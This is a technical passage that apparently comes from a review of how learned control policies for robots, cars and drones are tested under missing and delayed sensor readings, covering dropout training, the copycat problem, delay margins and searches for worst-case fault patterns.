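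One of the modified transformers, UniTS, did poorly throughout. It processes the history of each sensor channel separately before combining them, whereas the plain transformer processes the channels together. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suspect that this separation makes it harder to learn how the channels change together. If they are right, some of the useful information about a missing joint angle is in the readings from other joints, so a controller needs to relate the channels to each other as well as have their history.

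These results cover only very short outages. As calculated in the section on simulation, 39% of the readings were missing, but group outages averaged 1.1 steps, and only one in 10,000 lasts five steps or more. A channel's reading is present in at least one of two successive observations about 95% of the time, compared with 85% if losses were independent at the same drop rate. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can use the last few observations, but not whether it can control a robot through a long gap.

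The short outages also make the recurrent policies' weak results harder to explain. These policies can't have failed by forgetting too quickly, since the last reading of a missing value had usually arrived one step earlier. They may have had the difficulty with gaps that Vogt-Lowell and colleagues attribute to recurrent memories. Training may also be a cause. The paper lists one set of training settings for all the designs, and a recurrent network might need different settings or more than a million steps. In Hausknecht and Stone's flickering Pong, a recurrent network clearly beat a stack of ten screens, so which design does best seems to depend on the task and the training.

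The test conditions also favoured the policies, which had trained under the same failure process and received a mask showing exactly which channels were missing. The results measure reward, and median reward can stay high even if a third of the episodes end in a fall. Eight training runs are better than the usual three or fewer. But if the researchers computed their confidence intervals by resampling individual episodes instead of whole runs, the intervals are too narrow for predicting how a newly trained policy would perform, because episodes from the same run share one set of weights.

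### Which readings go missing

A policy can pass a dropout test without being trained for dropout if it does not need the missing readings immediately. In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) tested a simulated drone that keeps a target in the centre of its camera image. At each step, the readings derived from the image had a 20% chance of going missing. The rewards of two learned and two conventional controllers changed by −0.16% to +1.75%. The gains are well within the variation between runs.

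The drone's body sensors, which measure its speed, rotation and tilt, kept working throughout the dropout test. In a separate experiment, a policy trained without those sensors completed only 4.4% of its flights, compared with 97.1% for a policy with all inputs. A policy trained without camera readings completed every flight, although it followed the target poorly. The dropout test therefore removed only readings the drone does not need to stay in the air, for an average of 1.25 steps at a time. Jamwal and Chebrolu leave prolonged loss of the target to future work.

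Random noise on the same camera readings did far more damage than dropout, reducing the reward by 25% to 39%. The two tests were not equally severe, since noise affected every step and dropout only a fifth of them. Still, a tester who tried only dropout would have concluded that these controllers hardly depend on the quality of their camera data.

The timing of the loss also matters. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* reports that signals from a fusion experiment tend to drop out just before the plasma becomes unstable. In its tests, corrupting the last few steps of the input window raised a recurrent network's error by 212%, while a model based on summary statistics stayed comparatively stable. These are predictive models, not controllers, but the result agrees with Lee and Zhang's finding that a stale latest image disturbs a planner more than a stale earlier one.

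### MEMBOT's three tasks

Noronha and Liang tested a robot arm that loses whole observations, including the positions of its own joints. Their system, MEMBOT, has a memory that is first trained on demonstrations to reproduce the demonstrator's commands and reconstruct the observations. A policy for each task then learns by trial and error for 100,000 steps, and the memory keeps learning with it.

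Each observation arrived independently, with a probability that the researchers varied from 50% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. They used three training runs with 100 episodes each. The table gives success rates in per cent for the two kinds of memory and for a policy without memory.

| Task | Policy | All observations | 80% arrive | 50% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | State-space memory | 95 | 45 | 9 |
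| | Gated recurrent memory | 51 | 27 | 5 |
| | No memory | 46 | 24 | 1 |
| Press a handle | State-space memory | 82 | 62 | 7 |
| | Gated recurrent memory | 48 | 28 | 3 |
| | No memory | 39 | 20 | 1 |
| Close a drawer | State-space memory | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| | Gated recurrent memory | 72 | 72 | 66 |
| | No memory | 64 | 55 | 37 |

According to the MEMBOT paper's abstract, MEMBOT keeps "up to 80% of peak performance" when half the observations are missing. Only the results on the drawer task support this. On the other two tasks, the state-space version keeps less than 10% of its success rate.

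The table shows that policies with memory usually succeed more often, but much of that advantage is unrelated to dropout. In the plate task, the state-space version was already about twice as successful as the memoryless policy when every observation arrived. With 80% arriving, it kept 47% of its original success rate and the memoryless policy kept 51%. In the handle task, memory did help with the lost observations, since the state-space version kept 76% and the memoryless policy 52%. The text describes the policies as comparable when all observations arrive, which doesn't match the table and adds to the uncertainty.

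The drawer task may tolerate dropout because closing a drawer needs little feedback once the arm is pushing in the right direction. Even the memoryless policy succeeded in 37% of episodes with half of its observations missing. This explanation is more likely than Noronha and Liang's suggestion that the arm can rely on joint position readings between camera images, because their fault model replaces the entire observation with zeros, including joint positions.

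They also trained the recurrent memory on only the ten latest observations, and its success rates were within one percentage point of those with the full history on all three tasks at every level. Similar results are plausible because an outage of ten steps is rare when losses are independent, but these are suspiciously close. With 300 episodes per figure, two policies that both succeed half the time would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone. The two versions may have shared random numbers, or the figures may not come from fully separate runs.

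It is also unclear whether MEMBOT was trained with missing observations. The paper describes varying the masks during training, but lists training at different observation rates as future work. If the training data were complete, the collapse at 50% may come largely from zeros that were unfamiliar from training and not flagged as missing data. If training included gaps, the collapse would be stronger evidence that the tasks themselves need frequent observations.

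### Training with gaps

A common way to prepare a policy for dropout is to remove readings at random during training. *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* (Skand, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for robots whose sensors wear out, as an alternative to reconstructing missing values or retraining the policy after a failure. The policy learns to handle the filler values that replace missing readings, and to avoid relying on one sensor when another carries the same information. If it has a memory, it can also learn to use earlier readings.

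Suppose a car-following controller has a radar and a camera that both measure the gap perfectly, and its policy estimates the gap's deviation from its average as a weighted sum of the two readings. With complete data, any two weights that add up to 1 work equally well, so the policy may put all its weight on the radar. If the radar then fails and the software replaces its reading with the average gap, the policy no longer responds to the traffic.

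Now suppose that each reading goes missing independently with probability *p* during training. The weights with the smallest mean-square error are then

w_radar = w_camera = 1/(2 − p)

At p = 0.2, each weight is 0.56. If the true gap is 10 metres shorter than average and one sensor is missing, the policy acts as if the gap were 5.6 metres shorter, which is much better than not reacting. But when both sensors work, it acts as if the gap were 11.1 metres shorter, so the weights that help it tolerate a missing sensor also make it overreact by 11% in normal driving. A mask that shows which sensors are present can remove this overreaction, because the policy can then learn to give each sensor half the weight when both are present and full weight when one is alone.

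*La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that camera dropout during training clearly helped a robot-arm policy on altered tasks and did not measurably hurt it under normal conditions. The policy learns from demonstrations, and during training each eligible camera drops out with probability 10%, but at least one always remains. Without camera dropout, the success rate under normal conditions was 97.8% instead of 97.9% on one set of tasks and 85.0% instead of 85.6% on another. On LIBERO-Plus, a collection of 10,030 altered versions of the first set, success fell from 79.5% to 75.5%. Each comparison used a single training run, but three runs of the full policy differed by only 0.4 points on LIBERO-Plus.

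The choice of which camera to drop made a bigger difference in an earlier version of the policy:

| Success on altered tasks | Only the wrist camera drops out | Either camera drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed camera viewpoint | 11.4% | 43.8% |
| Noisy images | 42.0% | 67.1% |

A policy trained with the main camera always present can come to depend on it and fail when that camera's view changes. When either camera could drop out, the policy also trained without the main one, but the average number of missing cameras per training example rose from 0.10 to 0.19. Clémente and colleagues point out that both changes happened together, so the gain may come partly from more dropout and not only from including the main camera in the dropout.

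The benefit of camera dropout also depends on the rest of the training. On a second set of tasks, with clutter and new textures, dropping the wrist cameras during training raised success by 7.1 points in an early version. In the final version, which also trained on artificially altered images, success was 2.8 points higher without camera dropout, a difference that could be due to chance. Altered training images prepare a controller more directly for altered test images, so they may have made camera dropout redundant there.

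The altered tasks contain moved cameras and noisy images, so the 4.0-point gain and the larger gains show that dropout in training can make a policy less dependent on one exact view. They do not show whether the arm can finish its task after losing a camera, which would require removing a camera during the test.

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a permanent sensor failure on a simulated four-legged robot. The policies learned from 50 recorded runs in which each reading was visible with probability 100%, 70% or 50%. The researchers then permanently set one joint-angle reading to zero. With the weights frozen, reward fell significantly, so training with gaps did not protect the policies enough. When the policies were allowed to keep learning after the failure, the one from the 50% training partly recovered. This supports training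 with gaps as a starting point for further learning. However, a tolerance curve describes a policy with frozen weights, not one that keeps learning while it operates.

### Testing on the gaps used in training

If a tester draws faults from the same random process used in training, the policy faces only the kinds of patterns it trained on. Suppose a policy with a 16-step window trains with each observation dropped independently at a rate of 20%. On average, 3.2 of the 16 observations are missing, and more than 10 almost never are. The probability that all 16 are missing is 0.2¹⁶, or about 7 in a trillion, but a single 1.6-second outage would empty the window. A test that uses the training process would almost never include this case, even over many runs.

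The same applies to which channels fail together. Masks that drop channels independently rarely remove all the sensors on one power line at once. The drop rate can also differ, as it did in the tokamak and flickering-screen tests.

A useful test measures a policy separately on the faults used in training and on faults that were not in its training, such as longer outages, failures in different groups of channels or a sensor that never recovers. Results on the training faults show whether the training worked, and the difference between the two sets of results shows how much of the policy's tolerance depends on developers having guessed the faults correctly. Developers can also make the training faults more realistic. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate one quantity from other sensors, includes a method that masks whole channels at random and another that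 learns to reconstruct channels corrupted by realistic failures.

Training with masks also leaves open how to decide which sensors to mask on the road. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) addresses this with a simulated car on which up to five sensors fail. The failed sensors send distorted data, and the driving agent isn't told which ones they are, so it has to choose which inputs to trust. According to the paper, an earlier method trained with randomly masked sensors offers no way to make that choice.

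### Copying the last command

Memory can also make a policy worse, most clearly when the policy learns by imitating recorded driving. Human drivers change their commands slowly, so the previous command predicts the next one very well. Suppose a driver's command stays the same from one step to the next 98% of the time. A policy that always repeats the previous command matches the recording at 98% of steps, while one that chooses its command from the current gap might match it at only 95%. Training to match the recording favours the first policy, even though it never starts to brake and misses all 720 changes of command in an hour of driving recorded at 10 steps a second. When it drives by itself, it repeats its first command indefinitely.

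Researchers call this the copycat problem, and *Fighting Copycat Agents* (2020) is an early paper devoted to it. Removing past commands from the input does not solve it, because a policy can still work out roughly what the last command was from a history of gaps, though not from the current gap alone. Successive gaps show the closing speed, and changes in the closing speed show how hard the car has just been braking.

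When the latest readings are missing from a training example, the previous command may be the best available guess at what the driver did next. Training with heavy dropout can therefore teach a policy to copy its previous command, which is reasonable for a few tenths of a second but dangerous if it continues after the readings return. Developers can reduce this risk by also hiding the inputs that reveal past commands. Clémente and colleagues hide the arm's own position in 10% of their training examples, with the broader aim of reducing reliance on any single input. This raised success by about 4 points in an early version. In the final version, it raised success by 1.0 point on LIBERO-Plus and made no significant difference elsewhere. It is unclear from these figures whether the arm had been copying past commands.

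Policies that learn by trial and error are less likely to copy, because a simulated car that never brakes will crash and lose reward. The comparison of the four robots and the flickering-screen experiment both used this kind of training, so their evidence in favour of memory may not apply to a policy trained only on recordings.

Copying can also produce a misleadingly flat tolerance curve, because a policy that mostly repeats its last command hardly uses new observations. To detect this, a tester can change only the past commands in the policy's input history and measure how much the next command changes. For a policy that receives no past commands, the tester can have the car ahead brake suddenly while every sensor is working and time the policy's reaction. If the policy reacts late, a flat curve is not evidence that it can cope with missing observations.

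## What tests with delayed observations have found

When every observation arrives 0.3 seconds late, the policy's history has no gaps, and no mask marks anything as missing. But the policy bases each command on a situation that has already changed, and a constant delay, unlike an outage, lasts the whole drive. A policy that copes well with gaps therefore needs a separate test for delay.

### Braking on an old distance

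Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second and its distance readings arrive 0.3 seconds late. The car is then 6 metres closer to the lorry than the latest reading shows. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. Without delay, a policy that starts braking at a reading of 27 metres would stop with 2 metres to spare. With the delay, the true distance at that reading is 21 metres, and the car hits the lorry at 8 metres per second.

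Once the car is braking, the delayed speed reading is also too high, by 2.4 metres per second, because the car has slowed by that much in 0.3 seconds. The overestimated speed makes the policy brake harder and the overestimated distance makes it brake less, so the two errors partly cancel. In a real car, the wheel sensors may report speed almost immediately while the camera's distance estimate arrives late. A test that delays both channels equally would then be too lenient.

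### What past commands add

The policy can correct for much of the delay by using the commands it has already issued. Suppose the newest reading, 0.3 seconds old, puts the car 50 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second. Since then, the policy has issued one command to hold that speed and two to brake at 8 metres per second squared, each lasting 0.1 seconds. The car must now be 44.2 metres from the lorry, travelling at 18.4 metres per second. Without braking, it would be 44.0 metres away and still travelling at 20 metres per second. The delayed reading is the same in both cases, so only the commands distinguish them.

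For a delay of Δ steps, the policy's input becomes

x_t = (s_{t−Δ}, a_{t−Δ}, …, a_{t−1})

where *s* is the state of the car and its surroundings and *a* is a command. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht proved in 2003 that this description is complete when the delay is known and constant, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. "Complete" means that what happens next depends only on this description and the next command, as standard learning methods assume.

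A complete description still leaves out chance events since the last reading. If the lorry is moving and starts to brake, the car's inputs don't show the braking for 0.3 seconds, so the car needs a larger gap whatever its policy. The result also assumes that each observation shows the full state. Wang and colleagues argue that older observations add nothing once the policy has the newest one and the commands issued since then. This is reasonable for their simulated robots, but the car follower measures only the gap, so it still needs older readings to work out its closing speed.

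Another result from 2003 is that only the sum of the delays in sensing, computing and acting matters for the policy. Whether observations or actions are delayed by three steps, the car executes the command computed from the state three steps ago. A tester can therefore check a simulator by running both tests, which should give matching results after the first few steps of a run. The check works only if all channels are equally late.

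### When the delay varies or is unknown

If the delay varies but each reading has a timestamp, the timestamp can still be used to determine which commands to add to the policy's input. The input needs room for all the commands issued during the longest possible delay.

Without timestamps, the same reading is consistent with many present states. If a car is moving at a steady 20 metres per second and the delay is 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the car is 2 to 10 metres past the position in the reading. If the delay is constant, a history-dependent policy can estimate it by braking and counting the steps until its readings show a lower speed. This works poorly if the delay changes from reading to reading, so tests should include both changing delays and an unknown constant delay.

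### How much delay feedback can tolerate

Delay also limits how quickly a controller can correct an error. Suppose the car follower adjusts its speed in proportion to the error *e* in its gap, and the reading of that error is τ seconds old. Ignoring the time the car takes to change speed, the error follows

e′(t) = −k·e(t − τ)

where *k* is the correction rate. With *k* at 1 per second and no delay, the error shrinks by 63% each second. The car overshoots its target gap if kτ exceeds 0.37 (1/e, where e is Euler's number), and it swings back and forth ever more widely if kτ exceeds 1.57 (π/2).

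| Delay | Highest correction rate without overshoot | Rate above which the swings grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3.7 per second | 15.7 per second |
| 0.3 s | 1.2 per second | 5.2 per second |
| 0.5 s | 0.7 per second | 3.1 per second |
| 1.0 s | 0.4 per second | 1.6 per second |

This car can tolerate almost any constant delay by correcting slowly enough, but it then reacts too slowly when the car ahead brakes. An unstable system, such as the balanced pole in the previous section, cannot do this because its error grows while the controller waits.

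For such systems, control theory sets a limit on the delay margin. A controller has a delay margin of τ if it keeps the system stable at every constant delay from zero up to τ, without any adjustment. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (2018) gives the limit, which goes back to Middleton and Miller in 2007. If the system has unstable poles at r·e^{±iθ}, meaning that disturbances grow at a rate of r·cos θ and oscillate at a frequency of r·sin θ, the margin cannot exceed

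(1/r)·(π sin θ + 2 max{cos θ, θ sin θ})

If the unstable pole *p* is real, the error grows as e^{pt} without oscillating, so θ is zero and the limit is 2/p. For the balanced pole, the error grows by a factor of 1.2 every tenth of a second, so *p* is about 1.8 per second and the limit is about 1.1 seconds. An uncorrected error grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in a time of 2/p, whatever the value of *p*.

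The limit is lower for systems that first move the wrong way, such as a bicycle, which must steer briefly right to turn left. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) analyses a system with an unstable pole p at 0.1081 and a zero z at 10, which produces this behaviour. The system's limit is 2/p − 2/z, or 18.3 time units, compared with 18.5 without the zero. By the same formula, a zero at 0.2 would cut the limit to 8.5.

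Simple controllers fall well short of the limit. In a system with one state that grows at the rate *p*, a correction proportional to the delayed reading can never tolerate a delay of 1/*p*. If the correction rate is twice *p*, it tolerates delays up to 0.6/*p*, which is a third of a second at the balanced pole's growth rate.

The 2/p limit applies to linear time-invariant controllers, whose commands are a fixed linear function of past readings. It also assumes that one controller must work at every delay in the range without receiving the delay as an input. A neural network is nonlinear and can in principle infer the delay from the effects of its commands and adapt to it. A policy that receives the delay can calculate the present state from the old reading and act on that, which works at any constant delay if the model is perfect. But the calculation magnifies every error in the reading,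 as an outage does for the balanced pole.

A learned policy could therefore exceed 2/p in a valid test, and it could also fail far below 2/p. The limit is still useful for choosing which delays to test. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to steady an unstable mirror motion at the LIGO observatory for well over an hour in total. They varied the frequency of the instability during training. For such a system, a tester could calculate the limit for the fastest instability in the training range and test delays above and below it.

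### Comparing the remedies

Alves Neto's February 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, sorts the remedies into five families: adding past observations and commands to the input, recurrent memory, predicting the current state, training under varied conditions, and learning with explicit safety constraints. The survey's formula for the first family includes the current state as an input, but a policy with delayed observations does not have that state. It can instead use the version above, which takes the delayed state and the commands sent since then. The survey lists stability guarantees, long delays and standard benchmarks among the open problems, and Alves Neto finds that studies differ too much in their assumptions and test methods to compare easily.

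*Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, a 2021 conference paper, treated observation and action delays as random and adjusted the learning method's estimates of future reward to account for them.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared several remedies for delay on four simulated walking and running robots. They started with soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains two networks, a policy and a critic. The critic estimates future reward and is needed only during training, so it can learn from the true, undelayed states once they have arrived. They made this change first, then gave the policy its past commands, and finally added a network that predicts the current state from the delayed one and those commands. The table gives scores as a percentage of what the standard method achieves without delay.

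| Method | 1 step, constant | 4 steps, constant | 4 steps, varying | 12 steps, constant | 12 steps, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 40 | 5 | 18 | −1 | 2 |
| Critic learns from true states | 93 | 74 | 66 | 32 | 32 |
| Same, with past commands | 93 | 78 | 82 | 65 | 66 |
| Same, with prediction | 102 | 92 | 89 | 73 | 58 |

Past commands helped most at long delays, as the theory suggests, but they were not enough unless the critic received true states. When both networks received past commands but neither received true states, the average score at constant delays of four steps or more was 39%, compared with 76% when the critic had true states.

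Prediction did best at constant delays but scored lower than past commands at varying delays of 8 and 12 steps. This is plausible, because a predictor needs the delay to work out how far ahead to predict. In the braking example, a predictor that assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds estimates the car's position 4 metres too far back if the true delay is 0.5 seconds, which is twice the policy's 2-metre margin. If the true delay is 0.1 seconds, the estimate is 4 metres too far forward and the car brakes early. But the evidence for the ranking is weak. Averaged over varying delays of four steps or more, prediction scored 72.5% and past commands 77.0%, with standard errors of 14 and 9 points. The paper's text and table also give different figures for the 12-step delay, although both show prediction scoring lower.

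The paper defines a varying delay by its maximum, so a "12-step" delay in the varying column is probably shorter on average than one in the constant column. This would explain why the standard method scored higher with varying delays. Prediction scored lower with varying delays, even though they were probably shorter on average.

Policies with memory did poorly at constant delays of four steps or more. A recurrent policy that received its latest command at each step averaged 28%, and a transformer averaged 35%. Either can in principle work out the same information as a policy that receives the full list of commands, but it first has to learn which past commands matter, so having a memory does not guarantee that a policy can handle delay.

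Wang and colleagues trained a new policy for each delay, so their scores measure how well a method can learn when it trains with that delay. The scores are not tolerance curves, because they don't measure what happens to a finished policy when the delay changes. The effect of such a change matters more for a car whose computer slows down in heavy traffic.

Training over a range of random delays is meant to prepare one policy for changes in delay, but it can make the policy slow to react. If the car follower trains with delays of up to 0.5 seconds and cannot infer the delay, it must keep its correction rate at or below 0.7 per second to avoid overshooting. At a delay of 0.1 seconds, it could safely correct five times as fast. A history-dependent policy might avoid this compromise by inferring the delay. A tester can check this by comparing it at short delays with a policy trained only on short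 delays, then testing it at delays beyond its training range.

### Policies that plan several commands ahead

A large robot policy may take longer to compute a command than the robot takes to carry it out. Many such policies therefore compute a series of commands, called an action chunk, all at once, and compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

Suppose a robot executes 50 commands a second and each chunk covers one second. The policy starts computing a new chunk every half-second and takes 0.1 seconds to finish. The robot uses each chunk from when the observation behind it is 0.1 seconds old until that observation is 0.6 seconds old, so it acts on old information even when every sensor works normally. If computing takes longer than half a second, the current chunk runs out before the next is ready, and the robot has to stop or move without planned commands. This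 robot's tolerance curve could drop sharply at that point.

Switching between plans halfway through a movement may also send the arm into a cup if the old plan goes round the left of it and the new plan goes round the right. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, by Black, Galliker and Levine, addresses this by keeping the old plan's commands that the robot will execute before the new plan is ready, and generating the rest of the new plan to fit them.

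Simulators often stop the clock while the policy computes, which hides this delay. The tester has to measure the computing time on the robot's own hardware and add it to the simulation. Chen and colleagues did something similar with π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot commands. They trained it further to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two arms. From the real robot's logs, they found an execution delay of 83 milliseconds, or about five commands at 60 a second, and they simulated delays both shorter and longer than this.

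However, the policy's score measured how closely the arms' joints followed a recorded demonstration. An arm could therefore lose points for inserting the battery slightly late, or score well and still miss the slot. Among the other disturbances tested, strong image blur cut the score to a third of normal, while the largest change in gravity cut it only to 95%. In a policy that plans in chunks, one poor image can affect a whole series of commands.

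### Delay in the RobustRLlib benchmark

RobustRLlib, the library by Chen and colleagues whose delay functions appear in the section on simulation, contains 17 learning methods designed to withstand disturbances and 6 standard ones. Its benchmark has 273 test conditions. For most of these conditions, Chen and colleagues trained each method five times, froze the policies and ran each policy for 20 episodes in each condition. A score of 0 usually corresponds to random commands and 100 to expert or otherwise good performance.

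The specially designed methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. These averages come from 220 conditions that change properties such as gravity, friction and motor strength. No condition includes a delay, so the benchmark's main result is not evidence that these methods help with late observations.

The separate delay tests use the simulated hopping robot from the section on simulation. They delay observations by up to 16 milliseconds, or two control steps. Among methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, the one that performed best under execution delay had trained with varied gravity, body shape and motor strength, but not with delays. It may have learned gentler corrections, which tolerate more delay.

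In another test on the hopper, Chen and colleagues delayed commands by one or two steps, a setting they adapted from work on a humanoid robot. The policies had not trained with delay, and their score fell by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes a balancing robot fall instead of just slowing it down. The equivalence described above suggests that equally late observations would do similar damage. The drop is roughly similar to that of the standard method in the 2024 comparison, which lost 60% of its score at a constant one-step delay even though it had trained with that delay.

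A delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds is shorter than the interval between two frames of an ordinary camera. It would hardly affect a car, because the car's gap to the traffic ahead changes much more slowly than a hopper's balance. Testers therefore can't use the delay one system tolerates to predict what another will tolerate unless they also compare how quickly the two systems' errors grow.

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and measured how often it stayed up for 20 seconds with command delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. Three of the methods had trained under varied conditions, including delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds according to the paper, so only the longest delays were new to them. The paper's descriptions of the results are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, the two policies with the highest task scores survived only about a quarter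 of these runs, yet one method, SPiDR-PPO, kept both task score and survival high. According to an appendix, SPiDR-PPO led in both. The survival rate also combines several delays, so it does not show at which delay the robot begins to fall.

Results from a drawer-opening task show why safety should be measured separately from task success. Two methods each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes across 14 altered conditions, including delays of 50 and 67 milliseconds. SPiDR-PPO kept the strain on the arm's joint limits within the allowed budget in 84% of episodes, and the other method did so in none.

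### A quadcopter at 60 and 100 milliseconds

In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) tested delay on a simulated quadcopter. Every 100 milliseconds, its policy selects one of 81 conventional controllers rather than commanding the motors directly. The selected controller updates its commands every 20 milliseconds.

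The 81 controllers share a mathematical certificate. It is based on a single measure of the quadcopter's tracking errors,

V(z) = zᵀPz

where *z* lists the errors in position, speed and other quantities, and *P* is a fixed matrix. All the controllers push *V* back down before the errors reach their limits. The policy can therefore switch between them in any order without exceeding those limits. The proof assumes an exact model of the quadcopter and no delay.

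Tsai and colleagues compared this policy with a single fixed controller from the certified library and with a policy that selects from an uncertified library. Each controller in the uncertified library is stable by itself, but the researchers' calculation produced no measure *V* that works for all of them. The quadcopter had to reach a target within 3.66 seconds and then hover there. A run counted as safe if the quadcopter stayed at least 15 centimetres above the ground and no more than 6 metres away horizontally, and tilted no more than about 60 degrees.

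Without delay, all three policies were safe and on time in every run. When readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, the two policies that used the certified library were still safe and on time in every run. The policy with the uncertified library was safe in only 2% of runs, although it met the deadline in 81.5%. Most of its failures must therefore have come after the quadcopter reached the target, so a test that ended on arrival would have missed them. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe.

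The learned policy was safe in all 200 runs, in which five trained versions each flew the same 40 scenarios. Because runs in the same scenario may not be independent, the 95% lower bound on the success rate could be as low as 93% instead of 98.5%. Delay also reduced the benefit of learning. The learned policy's hovering error was about a fifth smaller than the fixed controller's without delay, but only a tenth smaller with a 60-millisecond delay.

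Tsai and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover delay, and something else may have protected the quadcopter. The certified and uncertified libraries also differ in how fast their controllers correct errors. Relative to a middle setting of 1, the speeds are 0.8, 1 and 1.2 in the certified library and 0.6, 1 and 1.6 in the uncertified one. In the idealised equations behind both libraries, a controller that corrects errors 1.6 times as fast tolerates only 1/1.6 as much delay.

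The fixed controller, which has a correction speed of 1, was safe at a delay of 60 milliseconds and failed at 100, so its limit is probably between the two. If the limit is inversely proportional to speed, a controller with a speed of 1.6 would have a limit between 38 and 63 milliseconds, and a 60-millisecond delay would exceed most of that range. The uncertified policy may therefore have failed because it selected faster controllers, rather than because it lacked certification. To separate the two explanations, a tester could fly each controller alone at delays of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 milliseconds, then compare certified and uncertified libraries with the same range of correction speeds.

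## Finding the worst pattern of faults

The harm a fault does depends on when it happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when its sensor stops for 1.5 seconds. On an empty road, the outage does no harm. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead just as the outage begins, the car covers 22.5 metres before it can react, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared and hits the pedestrian at about 10 metres per second. Randomly placed faults seldom coincide with such dangerous moments, so testers also need methods that search directly for the most harmful patterns.

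### Why random faults miss rare combinations

We assume that this car takes 10 readings a second, brakes at the first reading that shows the pedestrian, and keeps its speed while readings are missing. It needs 14.1 metres to stop, so it can lose at most the first ten readings after the pedestrian appears and still stop in time.

If each reading independently has a 20% chance of going missing, the probability of losing all 15 readings from that moment onwards is 0.2¹⁵, or 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹. A tester would need about 30 billion runs to expect one such case. Even the eleven losses that are enough to cause a collision all occur at that moment only once in 49 million runs.

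Putting one 15-step outage at a random time in every run is far better but can still hide the danger. In a 20-second scenario, only five of the 200 possible start times lead to a collision. The policy therefore succeeds in 97.5% of runs and, with enough runs, meets the 95% criterion from the section on tolerance curves, even though it hits the pedestrian whenever the outage covers the critical second.

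Some manoeuvres have more of these critical moments than others. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests of a driving system running on its own hardware, with faults such as dropped frames and delayed timestamps. The faults affected following another vehicle least, sharp turns moderately, and overtaking most. Averaging over all three would understate the risk of overtaking.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which checks selected inputs, from verification, which proves that a system behaves correctly for all inputs in a stated range. Falsification searches for an input that makes the system fail. More exhaustive methods generally work less well on large systems, so the choice of method depends on how many fault patterns the tester wants to cover and how simple the system is.

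### Sweeping through every single outage

For a single outage, the tester can try every case. The tester fixes one scenario, including the traffic and all random numbers, and runs it once without faults to confirm that the car gets through safely. The tester then repeats the scenario once for each combination of outage start time and length of interest, recording the smallest distance to other road users until well after the readings resume. A 20-second scenario at 10 readings a second has 200 start times. With lengths from 1 to 20 steps, the sweep takes 4,000 runs, or about 22 hours if the simulator runs in real time.

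The failures in the pedestrian example form a small triangle when plotted by the outage's start time and length. An 11-step outage causes a collision at one start time, a 15-step outage at five and a 20-step outage at ten. In total, 55 of the 4,000 runs fail. A real policy may have other weak spots. For example, if the camera image freezes after the car has begun to brake, successive images show a constant distance, and a policy that infers speed from them may release the brake.

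A coarser sweep can find the triangle of failures sooner. Testing every fifth start time with outages of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps takes 160 runs, three of which fail. The tester can then run the cases around those three. This sweep would miss a weak spot only one or two steps wide. Testing only the longest outage is also unsafe, because a shorter one may end just when the mixture of held and fresh readings in the policy's history is most misleading.

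The tester can save time by storing the simulation's state at each step and starting each run where its outage begins. The stored state has to include the policy's memory, the delay buffer and the state of the random number generators, or the continued run will differ from one simulated from the start.

For runs with two outages, the 4,000 single outages form about 8 million pairs, which would take five years to test in real time. For runs with three, there are over 10 billion combinations. If every reading can be present or missing, a 200-step run has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁶⁰.

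Combinations of faults can still matter. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated vehicle coped for 120 seconds with a delayed accelerator pedal sensor, but its behaviour went from safe to faulty when the pedal sensor was stuck and the engine speed sensor was delayed. The pedal fault differed between the two tests, so they don't show that the combination caused the faulty behaviour. A tester would also have to run the stuck pedal sensor and the delayed engine speed sensor separately to establish that.

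### Adaptive stress testing

For larger sets of patterns, a second learning program can search for those that make the policy fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three goals for such work: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing pursues the second. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state its objective as

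maximise p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T ∈ E

where x_t is the disturbance at step *t*, s_t is the state of the simulation, *p* is the probability of the disturbance, and *E* is the set of failures. In a dropout test, the disturbance is whether the reading goes missing, and *p* comes from the fault model. The search then works as follows:

1. The tester defines a failure and a measure *d* of how far a run was from one, such as the smallest distance to the pedestrian.
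2. At each step, the search program decides whether the reading goes missing, and the simulator advances by one step.
3. The program receives a reward of log p for its choice. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.
4. At the end of the run, it receives a fixed reward if the policy failed and a penalty of *d* if it did not.
5. Over many runs, reinforcement learning shifts its choices towards the sequences with the highest total reward.

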